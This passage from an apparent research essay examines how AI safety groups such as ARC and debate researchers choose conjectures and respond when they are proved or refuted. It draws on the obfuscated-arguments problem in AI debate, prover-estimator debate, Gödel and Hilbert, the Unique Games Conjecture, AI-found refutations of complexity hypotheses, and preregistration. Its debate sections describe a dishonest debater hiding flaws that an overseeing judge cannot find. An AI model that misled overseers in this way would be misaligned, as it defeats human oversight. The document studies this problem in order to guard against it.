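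Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be wrong by about 0.01. A flaw that Alice can't find herself therefore helps her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do well on average with computing power comparable to Alice's, although the computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of claims in each round.

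This protocol creates a difficulty for honest provers, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true claims at once. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the proof needs her to know the answers to her own smaller claims, and it needs her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

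If a conclusion needs 1,000 claims all to be true, ρ is 1,000. When exactly one claim is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the conclusion fails even though each claim has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the conclusion is whatever most studies support, and two-thirds of the studies support a drug. To change the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, would have to be wrong. So ρ is only 4, regardless of how many studies there are.

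When an argument isn't stable, an honest Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may also lose, so the protocol can reject true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying we should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. That suspicion is reasonable for a drug trial, but less so for a long calculation in which every step matters.

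Even people who accepted the theorem disagreed about how much it should change their minds. One reader of the announcement thought it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another replied that the problem now affected only whether honest debaters can win, and that debate's practical value would depend on how much it costs to train with it.

An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and became co-authors. A group that had reorganised its work around the first version would have been relying on a faulty proof.

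All three then helped to produce a simpler protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or chooses one of her claims to debate further. If Alice says that two-thirds of studies support her when fewer than half do, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error by picking one of them at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 support her, a single error could be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

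With 99 claims at each of three levels, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly be enough to expose one. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed only that Bob had a good reply to each particular Alice.

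Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgements but no information about how they reach them. All earlier theory of debate made that assumption. This negative result is useful because it shows that theorists have to drop the assumption to go further. It appeared only in October 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will drop it.

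Some theorists have continued to study all-powerful debaters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little the judge of such a debate needs to read. The judge needs only 23 bits to check the output of a circuit with about a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob uses 20 bits to point to a mistake, and the judge checks that gate's output against its two inputs. Obfuscated arguments can't arise here, because an all-powerful Bob can find any flaw. The 2020 discovery showed that it is unrealistic to assume all-powerful debaters, but the assumption is still useful for research.

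### Did the answers cause the changes?

The obfuscated arguments problem clearly shaped the later theory of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they set out to solve it, and in their protocol Bob gives probabilities to counter an opponent who hides a flaw that neither side can find. Money or staffing could explain why somebody was working on debate in 2025, but not why they designed that protocol.

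It is less clear how much the problem affected who worked on debate, or how many people did. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded ARC, and Barnes later founded METR, which evaluates AI models. Either might have left debate anyway. Irving did his part of the 2025 work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Australian government funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Public money for AI safety could have revived work on debate even if theorists had no promising repair.

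Better models also made new experiments possible. In 2020 people had to stand in for AI debaters, but by 2023 and 2024 several teams were running debates between language models, with some positive results. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, describes human-moderated debate between AI systems as his team's main agenda in this area and traces it to the 2018 proposal. Much of this experimental work came before prover-estimator debate, so the lack of a general solution to obfuscated arguments had not kept researchers from working on debate.

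Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a related method that also breaks hard questions into easier ones, may have been set back more. Barnes and Christiano thought the same problem could limit IDA. A reader later asked whether this was the main reason interest in IDA had declined so much, but nobody answered in that discussion.

ARC had ranked its conjectures and had a fallback, so it was better prepared for an answer than the debate researchers were, but there is less sign that an answer redirected its work. One likely reason is that the debate experiments broke the method people were using, and they could reproduce the failure on every question they had been studying, whereas ARC's theorem applied to detectors that see only the finished model, and ARC had already been planning for almost two years to look at training as well.

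## What did mathematicians and computer scientists do when guiding conjectures were settled or left open?

When obfuscated arguments undermined debate, theorists kept the method and looked for a narrower guarantee. Mathematicians had done much the same in the 1930s, after Kurt Gödel showed that a programme David Hilbert launched about ten years earlier couldn't succeed in its original form.

### Hilbert's programme

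Around 1900, set theorists reasoned freely about infinite collections, and some of their reasoning led to contradictions. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to write down all their methods as a formal system of axioms and rules, and then prove that the system could never produce a contradiction. The proof had to be finitary, meaning it could use only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even people suspicious of infinity would accept.

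A consistency proof would have justified infinite methods as a shortcut. Suppose somebody used them to prove Goldbach's conjecture, but some even number greater than 2 was not the sum of two primes. Anyone could confirm that exception by ordinary calculation within the system. The system would then contain both a proof and a disproof of the conjecture, which is impossible if it is consistent. So even someone who thought infinite sets were a fiction could trust the proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

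By 1928, Hilbert believed that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had essentially proved the consistency of arithmetic. Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that they couldn't have done so by finitary means. The first theorem, in its modern form, is that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

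Gödel constructed a statement G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system had a proof of G, one could check that proof inside the system and so refute G, and the system would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. This argument also works inside the system, so if the system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

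Finitary reasoning seems to be only a small part of arithmetic, so if the methods of arithmetic can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, finitary methods can't either.

People close to the programme disagreed about what to do next. Von Neumann thought it had failed and largely stopped working on the foundations of mathematics. Hilbert wrote in 1934 that Gödel's results showed only that proof theorists had to use finitary methods in a sharper way. Gödel had at first also allowed that the programme might survive, because some finitary arguments might not be expressible in the systems he had studied.

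In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, who had worked with Hilbert in Göttingen, used one stronger principle to prove that arithmetic is consistent. He measured the complexity of formal proofs with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. He showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal, and so on without end. But a sequence of ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so there is no proof of a contradiction. The ordinals Gentzen needed lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Arithmetic can't prove that every decreasing sequence of these ordinals ends, so Gentzen's proof is compatible with Gödel's theorem.

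This was less reassuring than Hilbert wanted, because someone who doubts arithmetic may also doubt the principle about ordinals. But it gave proof theorists a way to measure the strength of a formal system, and they later found the corresponding ordinals for systems much stronger than arithmetic.

Others, Georg Kreisel and Solomon Feferman, made Hilbert's programme relative by asking which parts of mathematics could be justified by which weaker assumptions, instead of seeking one justification for everything. Some parts meet Hilbert's original standard. Stephen Simpson argued in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (1988) that a system called WKL₀ can prove many standard theorems about continuous functions. WKL₀ uses infinite sets, but any equation it proves for all whole numbers also has a finitary proof.

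Gödel refuted a claim about the whole of mathematics, but many claims about parts of it survived. His proof also showed which step was impossible, so researchers knew what they had to give up. ARC would be in a similar position if a refutation of its conjecture relied on a few strange circuits and showed what made them strange.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where each variable is a whole number from 0 to p − 1 and the arithmetic wraps around at p, like the hours on a clock. The games are "unique" because the value of one variable in an equation determines the value of the other. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable, using the equations to work out the others, and trying a different guess after a contradiction. But if 1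 per cent of the equations are wrong, this method fails, because a chain of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing a wrong one.

Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, published Dana Moshkovitz's plain statement of the conjecture, which she, a complexity theorist, had worked on since about 2009. The conjecture is that, for large enough p, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to find values that satisfy 1 per cent of the equations, even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent.

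Khot's conjecture, if true, has consequences for many problems that nobody can solve exactly in a reasonable time. One is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient algorithm that always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, under the conjecture, algorithms of the same family are the best possible for every problem where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

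A refutation would probably have come from a fast algorithm for unique games. Raghavendra and David Steurer showed that such an algorithm would also solve the problem of finding a small group of points with few links to the rest of a network. It wouldn't automatically have improved on 87.8 per cent for Max-Cut, but researchers could have hoped to adapt its ideas. They would therefore have had reason to stop looking for better algorithms after a proof, and a new algorithm to build on after a refutation.

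Researchers tried both to prove and to refute the Unique Games Conjecture while it was open. In 2005, Khot and Nisheeth Vishnoi used ideas from the conjecture to disprove a claim in geometry that had seemed unrelated, and their disproof held whether or not the conjecture was true. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that was much faster than exponential, though still too slow to refute the conjecture. Some people took this as a reason to doubt the conjecture.

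The best evidence for it came in 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of the 2-to-2 games theorem. In these games, the value of one variable leaves two possible values for the other instead of one. The theorem implies Khot's conjecture with 50 per cent in place of 99. It also strengthened a limit on approximating the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. A simple algorithm finds a set at most twice as large as necessary. Before 2018, guaranteeing a factor below about 1.36 was known to be NP-hard, and the theorem raised this threshold to about 1.41. The full conjecture implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard.

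An OpenAI model proved the full conjecture in October 2026, and a computer has checked a Lean version of the proof. Moshkovitz then spent several weeks working through the proof with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others. Earlier attempts used two standard codes, which represent a variable's value redundantly so that a few spot checks can catch errors. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture in November explaining where those attempts got stuck and how a new tree-shaped code avoids the problem. Experts are now writing more readable versions of the proof.

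The proof changes less for people who design algorithms. Anyone who already believed the conjecture had a reason to stop trying to beat 87.8 per cent. OpenAI also proved, without assuming the conjecture, that the best known approximations for Max-Cut and other constraint problems can't be improved. These results all still assume that P and NP differ. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes they do but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

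### When the conjecture was the goal

Settling a conjecture affects researchers who rely on it differently from those trying to prove it. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that certain polynomials with many yes-or-no variables always have one variable that substantially influences the result. If the conjecture is true, quantum computers answering yes-or-no questions about random data never need enormously fewer reads of that data than classical computers do.

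In November 2026 a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof of the conjecture that it had found with an Anthropic model. The result changed little for quantum computing, because it ruled out a kind of speed-up that most experts already doubted. But Aaronson writes that some graduate students and experts in Fourier analysis had organised their whole research programmes around proving the conjecture. They had been right that it was true, but now needed new problems to work on.

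Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed geometric complexity theory to attack P versus NP with algebraic geometry. They first aimed to show that permanents are much harder to compute than determinants, which are similar quantities with known fast methods. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that permanents need more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and he could not say what it means for the programme's future. The proof achieves the programme's first goal without giving evidence that the programme's methods work.

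The same could happen to an alignment group. If somebody proved ARC's conjecture without using heuristic arguments, ARC would have been right about the conjecture but would have learned little about its own methods.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. Each rule in a 3-SAT formula involves three variables. Under the strong version, SETH, no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings of a formula's n variables as the rules get longer. SETH implies ETH, so when OpenAI's algorithm refuted ETH in October 2026, it also refuted SETH.

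The algorithm is only barely faster than exponential. Ignoring constants, its running time is:

2^(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 1 when n is 65,536, and it doesn't fall to a half until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow expects the algorithm will never beat the method that practical programs already use for such formulas. So the informal belief that large, hard formulas can't be solved in practice has barely changed, even though the formal hypothesis is false.

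The refutation mattered more to theorists, who had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other algorithms were close to the best possible. For example, we can find k people in a network of n who all know each other by checking every group of k, which takes time proportional to about nᵏ. According to Computational Complexity, ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better. Similarly, we can search n lists of 0s and 1s for two that never have a 1 in the same place by comparing every pair. This takes about n² steps, and SETH implied that no algorithm could lower the exponent.

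The title of a well-known paper by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk (2015) states the risk that SETH is false: *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)*. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Backurs and Indyk showed that a much faster way to calculate it would give a faster algorithm for satisfiability. They did not show the converse, so refuting SETH would not by itself give a faster way to compare strings.

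The OpenAI algorithm leaves some problems unaffected. For example, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

SETH was one of three assumptions behind fine-grained complexity, the study of whether a problem solvable in, say, n² steps can be solved in fewer. The other two concerned 3SUM (deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero) and APSP (finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network). Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) trace the use of all three to before the field had a name. A page of open problems, *ETH, 3SUM, APSP*, calls them independent pillars because no one could show that any of them implied another. Anthropic's AI had refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures earlier in October, so all three fell within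 a month, though a theorist might have hoped that the others would survive if one fell.

Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, suggested replacements on 1 November:

| Problem | What the old conjecture ruled out | The algorithm that refuted it | What a new conjecture could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | An exponent below 2 | n^1.9992 | An exponent below 1.5 |
| APSP | An exponent below 3 | n^2.9995 | An exponent below 2.5 |
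| 3-SAT | Time below 2^(cn) for every c above 0 | The formula above | Time of 2^(nᶜ) for some c between 0 and 1 |

For a million numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm would save about 1 per cent of the steps if the old and new algorithms had equal constant factors. Replacing the exponent 2 with 1.5 in the conjecture is therefore a large change in response to a small improvement, and Gasarch gives no reason for choosing 1.5. He jokes that the new conjecture will last until AI finds an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999.

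The new conjecture for 3-SAT is better supported. If translating a problem into 3-SAT turns n variables into n³, a running time of 2^(nᶜ) becomes 2^(n^(3c)), which has the same general form. So the new conjecture is roughly the claim that NP as a whole has no algorithms far below exponential time. The refutation doesn't come close to giving such algorithms, so that claim survives. But it is too weak to show that an algorithm taking n² steps is the best possible, which was the main use of SETH.

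Other researchers tried to understand the refutation. OpenAI asked the theorist Ryan Williams to lead this work, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent them completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The three produced a clearer version before the release and set up a website to discuss the result. They also planned an online review by the end of the year, an in-person meeting in 2027, and a working group to write a fully readable proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another in *An elementary refutation of ETH* about a month later.

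The algorithm also brought small gains. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that it gives a faster way to simulate a machine that can guess, and Gasarch pointed out that the 15 to 20 problems known to be equivalent to 3SUM now all have slightly faster algorithms. No one at ARC appears to have said publicly what the refutation means for ARC's conjectures.

### Why few people look for counterexamples

About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a post on why people believed ETH, the 3SUM conjecture and the APSP conjecture. For each, his only reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms and that he thought it was true. P ≠ NP had further support, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Gasarch wished the other three had a similar theorem.

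Many failed attempts to refute a conjecture are good evidence for it only if people tried seriously. The mathematician Igor Pak argued in *What if they are all wrong?* (December 2020) that when a field is confident of a conjecture, its members concentrate on proving it and neglect the search for counterexamples. Their confidence then comes partly from not having looked. He compared some conjectures to the destinations of a multi-generation spaceship, and asked whether it makes sense to keep flying if there may be nothing there.

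In 2024, Pak helped to refute the bunkbed conjecture, which had seemed obvious for about 40 years. It concerns two identical copies of a network, stacked like a bunk bed, with some points joined to their copies by vertical posts and links removed at random. The conjecture was that a point on the lower level is always at least as likely to be connected to any other point on that level as to that other point's copy above. According to IFLScience, Pak wrote that one should look for counterexamples to any conjecture, "especially if everyone else is so sure".

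Pak and his colleagues Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin first searched all small networks by computer and then tried AI tools, but found no counterexample. They found one by adapting Lawrence Hollom's counterexample to a related conjecture, in which a link could join three points at once. According to UCLA Mathematics, their final network has 7,222 points and 14,422 links, and the upper path is more likely by about 1 in 10^6,500. No simulation could have detected such a small difference, so they had to prove that it exists. ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits could also miss a counterexample, since it might appear only in a large and carefully constructed circuit.

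A reputation for difficulty can have a similar effect. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, which makes the reputation partly self-fulfilling. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

This was less of a problem for the Unique Games Conjecture because respected researchers doubted it and worked on algorithms that might have refuted it. Many people also doubt ARC's conjecture, but few seem to be trying to refute it, so their doubt is weaker evidence against it than a long series of failed attempts to prove it would be.

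### Mathematics has no deadline

After most of these answers, researchers turned to closely related questions. Gentzen added a principle, Gasarch lowered some exponents, and researchers who had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture began by studying someone else's proof. Their skills still suited the nearest open question, and they had time to find out whether it was a good one. Gentzen's proof came five years after Gödel's theorems, and Simpson's paper came more than fifty years after Gentzen's proof.

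ARC may not have five years, and if a narrower version of its agenda takes ten years to succeed, AI might already have made the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. A partial result is also less useful to ARC than to a logician. Simpson could justify one part of mathematics and leave the rest for later, but a developer who can explain only some of a model's behaviour still has to decide whether to release the model.

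Mistakes could also be harder to correct in alignment. When the three assumptions of fine-grained complexity were refuted, three chapters of a new textbook that Gasarch had written with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi became obsolete. The authors can revise them in a later edition. If a company relied on a false assumption about how to detect deception and released a powerful model as a result, it might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

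## How should one choose a conjecture when AI can settle many of them?

A group with a deadline used to have a good reason to ignore most open conjectures, because nobody was likely to settle them in time, but that reason is getting weaker. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had been open for about 17 years when the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) put its research system on it. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

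A successful run took three days, but companies seldom announce failed runs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he was surprised not to find the conjecture among the results OpenAI released in October, since OpenAI had surely tried it. People outside these companies therefore can't tell what share of attempts succeed.

Even so, the chance of a timely answer has clearly risen. In the earlier payoff example, a full answer was worth 22.5q to the group, where q is the chance that it arrives before the group has to choose. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.6, that value rises from 2.25 to 13.5. The search took effort valued at 5.75, so it would not have been worthwhile before but would be now. A conjecture whose answer would change no plan is still worth nothing at any value of q, so a group loses more by picking the wrong conjecture as provers improve.

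### Can AI choose the conjecture too?

So far, AI models seem worse at judging research directions than at solving problems others have chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

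These figures are rough. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse on the other 18, where both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal fitted the question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a group choosing between conjectures for one agenda makes this kind of comparison, since all the candidates fit the agenda.

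*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models are better at identifying a field's broad directions than at forming specific plans. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with research published in 2026. The proposals often shared tasks and methods with the published research, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the others on expected success.

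A field's next steps are a doubtful standard for choosing conjectures, however, because researchers can neglect their field's assumptions for years. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids this problem by not treating researchers' choices of what to do next as correct. When models disagreed with the researchers who wrote 19 machine-learning papers, the models often moved towards scaling up or generalising the result. That may be sensible, but it doesn't test whether the work rests on a false assumption.

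### What a prover needs

A machine prover needs a statement in which every term has a definition. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture meets this requirement. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, averaged over all settings. PSI gives this example:

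f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect if x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that some variable always has influence at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. A computer can check a proof of this without any information about quantum computers.

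Nobody can give a prover the matching sampling principle in the same way, because "mechanistic" has no definition. The Alignment Research Center offers a rule of thumb, which it admits isn't entirely correct, that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. If a group formalized this by requiring the algorithm to be deterministic, the principle would be trivially true for random networks of a given size. The error of ordinary sampling is the average error over every possible list of N inputs, so at least one fixed list must do at least as well. A program with that list built in would meet the requirement even though it still works by sampling.

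A prover also tests a conjecture exactly as written. Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the no-coincidence conjecture seems to contain a mistake that makes the "rare" property common, and a prover might refute it for that reason alone. That refutation would reveal nothing about neural networks, but it would expose the mistake with little effort. A group could use a prover to correct its conjecture before relying on any answer.

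Some conjectures will never yield a proof, however good the prover. ARC thinks its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms. But if a prover is good enough at finding refutations, its failure to find one is useful evidence. Suppose the group in the payoff example gives its belief a probability of 0.5, and the prover has a 0.6 chance of refuting it if it is false. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the belief is true is:

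0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

The group should commit to its agenda at any probability above 0.6, so the failed search changes its plan. With a weaker prover, which had only a 0.2 chance of finding a refutation, the probability rose only to 0.56 and the group kept hedging. The search is now worth 10.5, even though nobody can prove the conjecture:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 71.4 − 57.5 ≈ 10.5

For ARC's conjecture, a 0.6 chance would be far too optimistic, because any refutation would also prove that P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem in late November 2026. A group would need some evidence of how often the prover refutes false conjectures of similar difficulty before reading much into a failed attempt at refutation.

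### Writing down the response first

Before starting a prover, a group can write a short plan:

1. Write down the informal belief next to the formal statement.
2. List the other assumptions that the agenda needs.
3. For each answer, record the next action, its budget and the date it starts.
4. Collect probabilities from supporters and critics.
5. Test small cases, and look for trivial ways in which the statement could be true or false.
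6. Say which repairs to the statement are allowed.
7. Set a date for acting without an answer.

Medical researchers and psychologists have tested the idea behind the third step by preregistering studies. They record the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data, so that they can't pick whichever outcome looks best afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Registration then became standard, and only 2 of the next 25 trials reported one. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

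A theorem leaves less room for this kind of selection, since nobody can choose a more convenient answer after seeing the proof. People can still decide how much the answer matters to them. A group whose conjecture has just been refuted will find reasons why the formal statement never captured its belief, and some of those reasons may be good. If the group wrote down its planned response beforehand, outsiders can at least see that it has changed its mind.

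The limits of preregistration would apply here as well. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that only two had followed their plans exactly. Nine disclosed none of their deviations. So a written plan does little unless someone compares it with what happened, and a critic of the agenda would be a good person to do this. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) objects that recording a prediction doesn't improve a poor theory. Similarly, recording how a group will respond to a conjecture doesn't make the conjecture a better choice.

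A plan can also go out of date, so it seems reasonable to let a group revise it until the answer arrives, as long as the group dates each change and keeps the old version. There may not be much time for revisions. If a run can produce a proof by its third day, the group needs a plan before the run begins.

### An example: random recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) feeds its results back into itself and applies the same weights at every step. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center wrote that finding a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on random RNNs might be major progress towards the full principle. It expected this to be much harder than for random MLPs, which have different weights in each layer.

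The difficulty comes from reusing the weights. Suppose a weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The product of two independent weights is 0 on average, but a weight multiplied by itself is always 1. An estimator that treated each step's weights as new would miss such effects, which could build up over many steps.

RNNs can also carry out any computation if they are large enough and run for long enough, and ARC thinks that interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random RNN than in a random MLP. Even rare structure would be a problem for an estimator. Suppose that a network outputs 0 or 1, that the average output is almost always 0.5, and that one random network in 10,000 has some structure that makes it always output 1. An estimator that always returns 0.5 has an average squared error of:

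0.5² ÷ 10,000 = 0.000025

Sampling has the same error with 10,000 samples. If there is time for more samples, sampling will be more accurate than the estimator unless the estimator can recognise the unusual networks. Because the weights are random, there is no training process from which to record an explanation, so the estimator would have to search for structure itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that two of ARC's five researchers divide their time between a general estimator and methods for particular architectures. Their plan could look like this:

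| Step | Entry | Whose entry? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal belief | A mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random RNNs. | ARC's |
| 1. Formal statement | Take random ReLU networks of width n that run for n steps. In the time needed for n² samples, some algorithm achieves a smaller average squared error than sampling, by a factor that grows with n. | Illustrative |
| 2. Other assumptions | An estimator that works on random networks also works on any network that can't be compressed. For trained networks, training leaves enough time to find a compressed form. | ARC's, though it is unsure about the compressed form |
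| 3. After a proof | Within a month, both researchers move to the general estimator for six months, with $200,000 for compute. | Illustrative |
| 3. After a refutation | Within a month, both move to particular architectures for six months, with the same budget. | Illustrative |
| 4. Probabilities | Supporters give the statement 0.7 and critics give it 0.2. | Illustrative |
| 5. First small case | Run networks of width 256 for four steps. | Illustrative |
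| 6. Allowed repairs | The group may change the activation function or the scale of the weights once. It may not exclude networks because the estimator failed on them. | Illustrative |
| 7. No answer | On 30 June 2027, both move to explaining small trained networks. | Illustrative, but within the period in which Christiano thinks failure could become clear |

The formal statement leaves out "mechanistic" and requires something that ordinary sampling can't do, so a prover could attempt both a proof and a refutation. But these changes also make the statement fit ARC's belief less closely. A refutation would show only that no algorithm beats sampling by a growing factor, which is compatible with the matching sampling principle. A proof might rely on a clever form of sampling, as many of the best entries did in the first phase of ARC's public contest. To address this, the group could name three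 people in advance, at least one of them a critic, to decide whether the algorithm in a proof really analyses the network.

The assumptions in the second step come from Neyman's sketch of a proof by compression, in which an estimator for random networks would also work on trained networks given to it in compressed form. But Neyman was unsure whether anyone could find the compressed form during training. If the researchers thought finding it was very unlikely, a proof would give them little reason to move to the general estimator, and they should look for another conjecture before spending time on the remaining steps.

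Looking for trivial answers would quickly reveal flaws in some versions of this problem. Suppose the group had chosen the activation function tanh instead of ReLU, with no constant terms. Negating every input would then negate the output, so the average over normally distributed inputs would be exactly 0. An algorithm that ignored the weights and returned 0 would have no error. A prover would find this in moments, and the group might mistakenly announce that it had solved random RNNs.

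The number of steps needs similar care, because ARC's method for random MLPs seems to get worse as depth grows relative to width. An RNN of width n that runs for n steps is as deep as it is wide, and sampling already did well in the first phase of the contest, where the depth was only an eighth of the width. If ARC's method failed on such an RNN, the cause could be either the shared weights or the number of steps. But the method clearly beat sampling on MLPs with four layers of width 256. If that advantage disappeared when the only change was to share the weights, the group would know that sharing was the cause. This experiment should take days rather than months.

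Which answer would change a person's plans depends on how likely they think the conjecture is to be true. With the payoffs from the earlier example, someone at 0.7 would already commit to the general estimator, so only a refutation would change their plan. Someone at 0.2 would already have abandoned it, so only a proof would change theirs. The conjecture is one-sided for each of them but two-sided for the group, because either answer would change someone's plan. If the group averaged their views and got 0.45, it would have a reason to hedge.

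The researchers in TASTE often disagreed too. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. According to Baig and colleagues, agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 per cent, only for judgements about which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion. A group should probably ask people for their probabilities before and after they talk to each other, and record how confident they are each time.

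Critics are worth asking even if they have no counterargument. Since the late 1960s, researchers had wondered how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps, and every method needs at least about n², because it has to read all the numbers. The best possible exponent is called ω, and many experts expected it to be 2. OpenAI proved in October and November 2026 that ω is 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that his colleagues were often extremely confident that ω was 2, while he doubted it but had no strong argument for a larger number. A record of only the confident experts' views would have made the question look almost settled.

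Aaronson was also wrong to expect that proving ω is greater than 2 would not be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. When a group estimates q, it may therefore do better to look at recent results than to ask experts how hard the problem feels. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another example from the same week. Anthropic released its proof about the difficulty of computing permanents, a problem from the 1970s, and OpenAI released a separate proof later that day.

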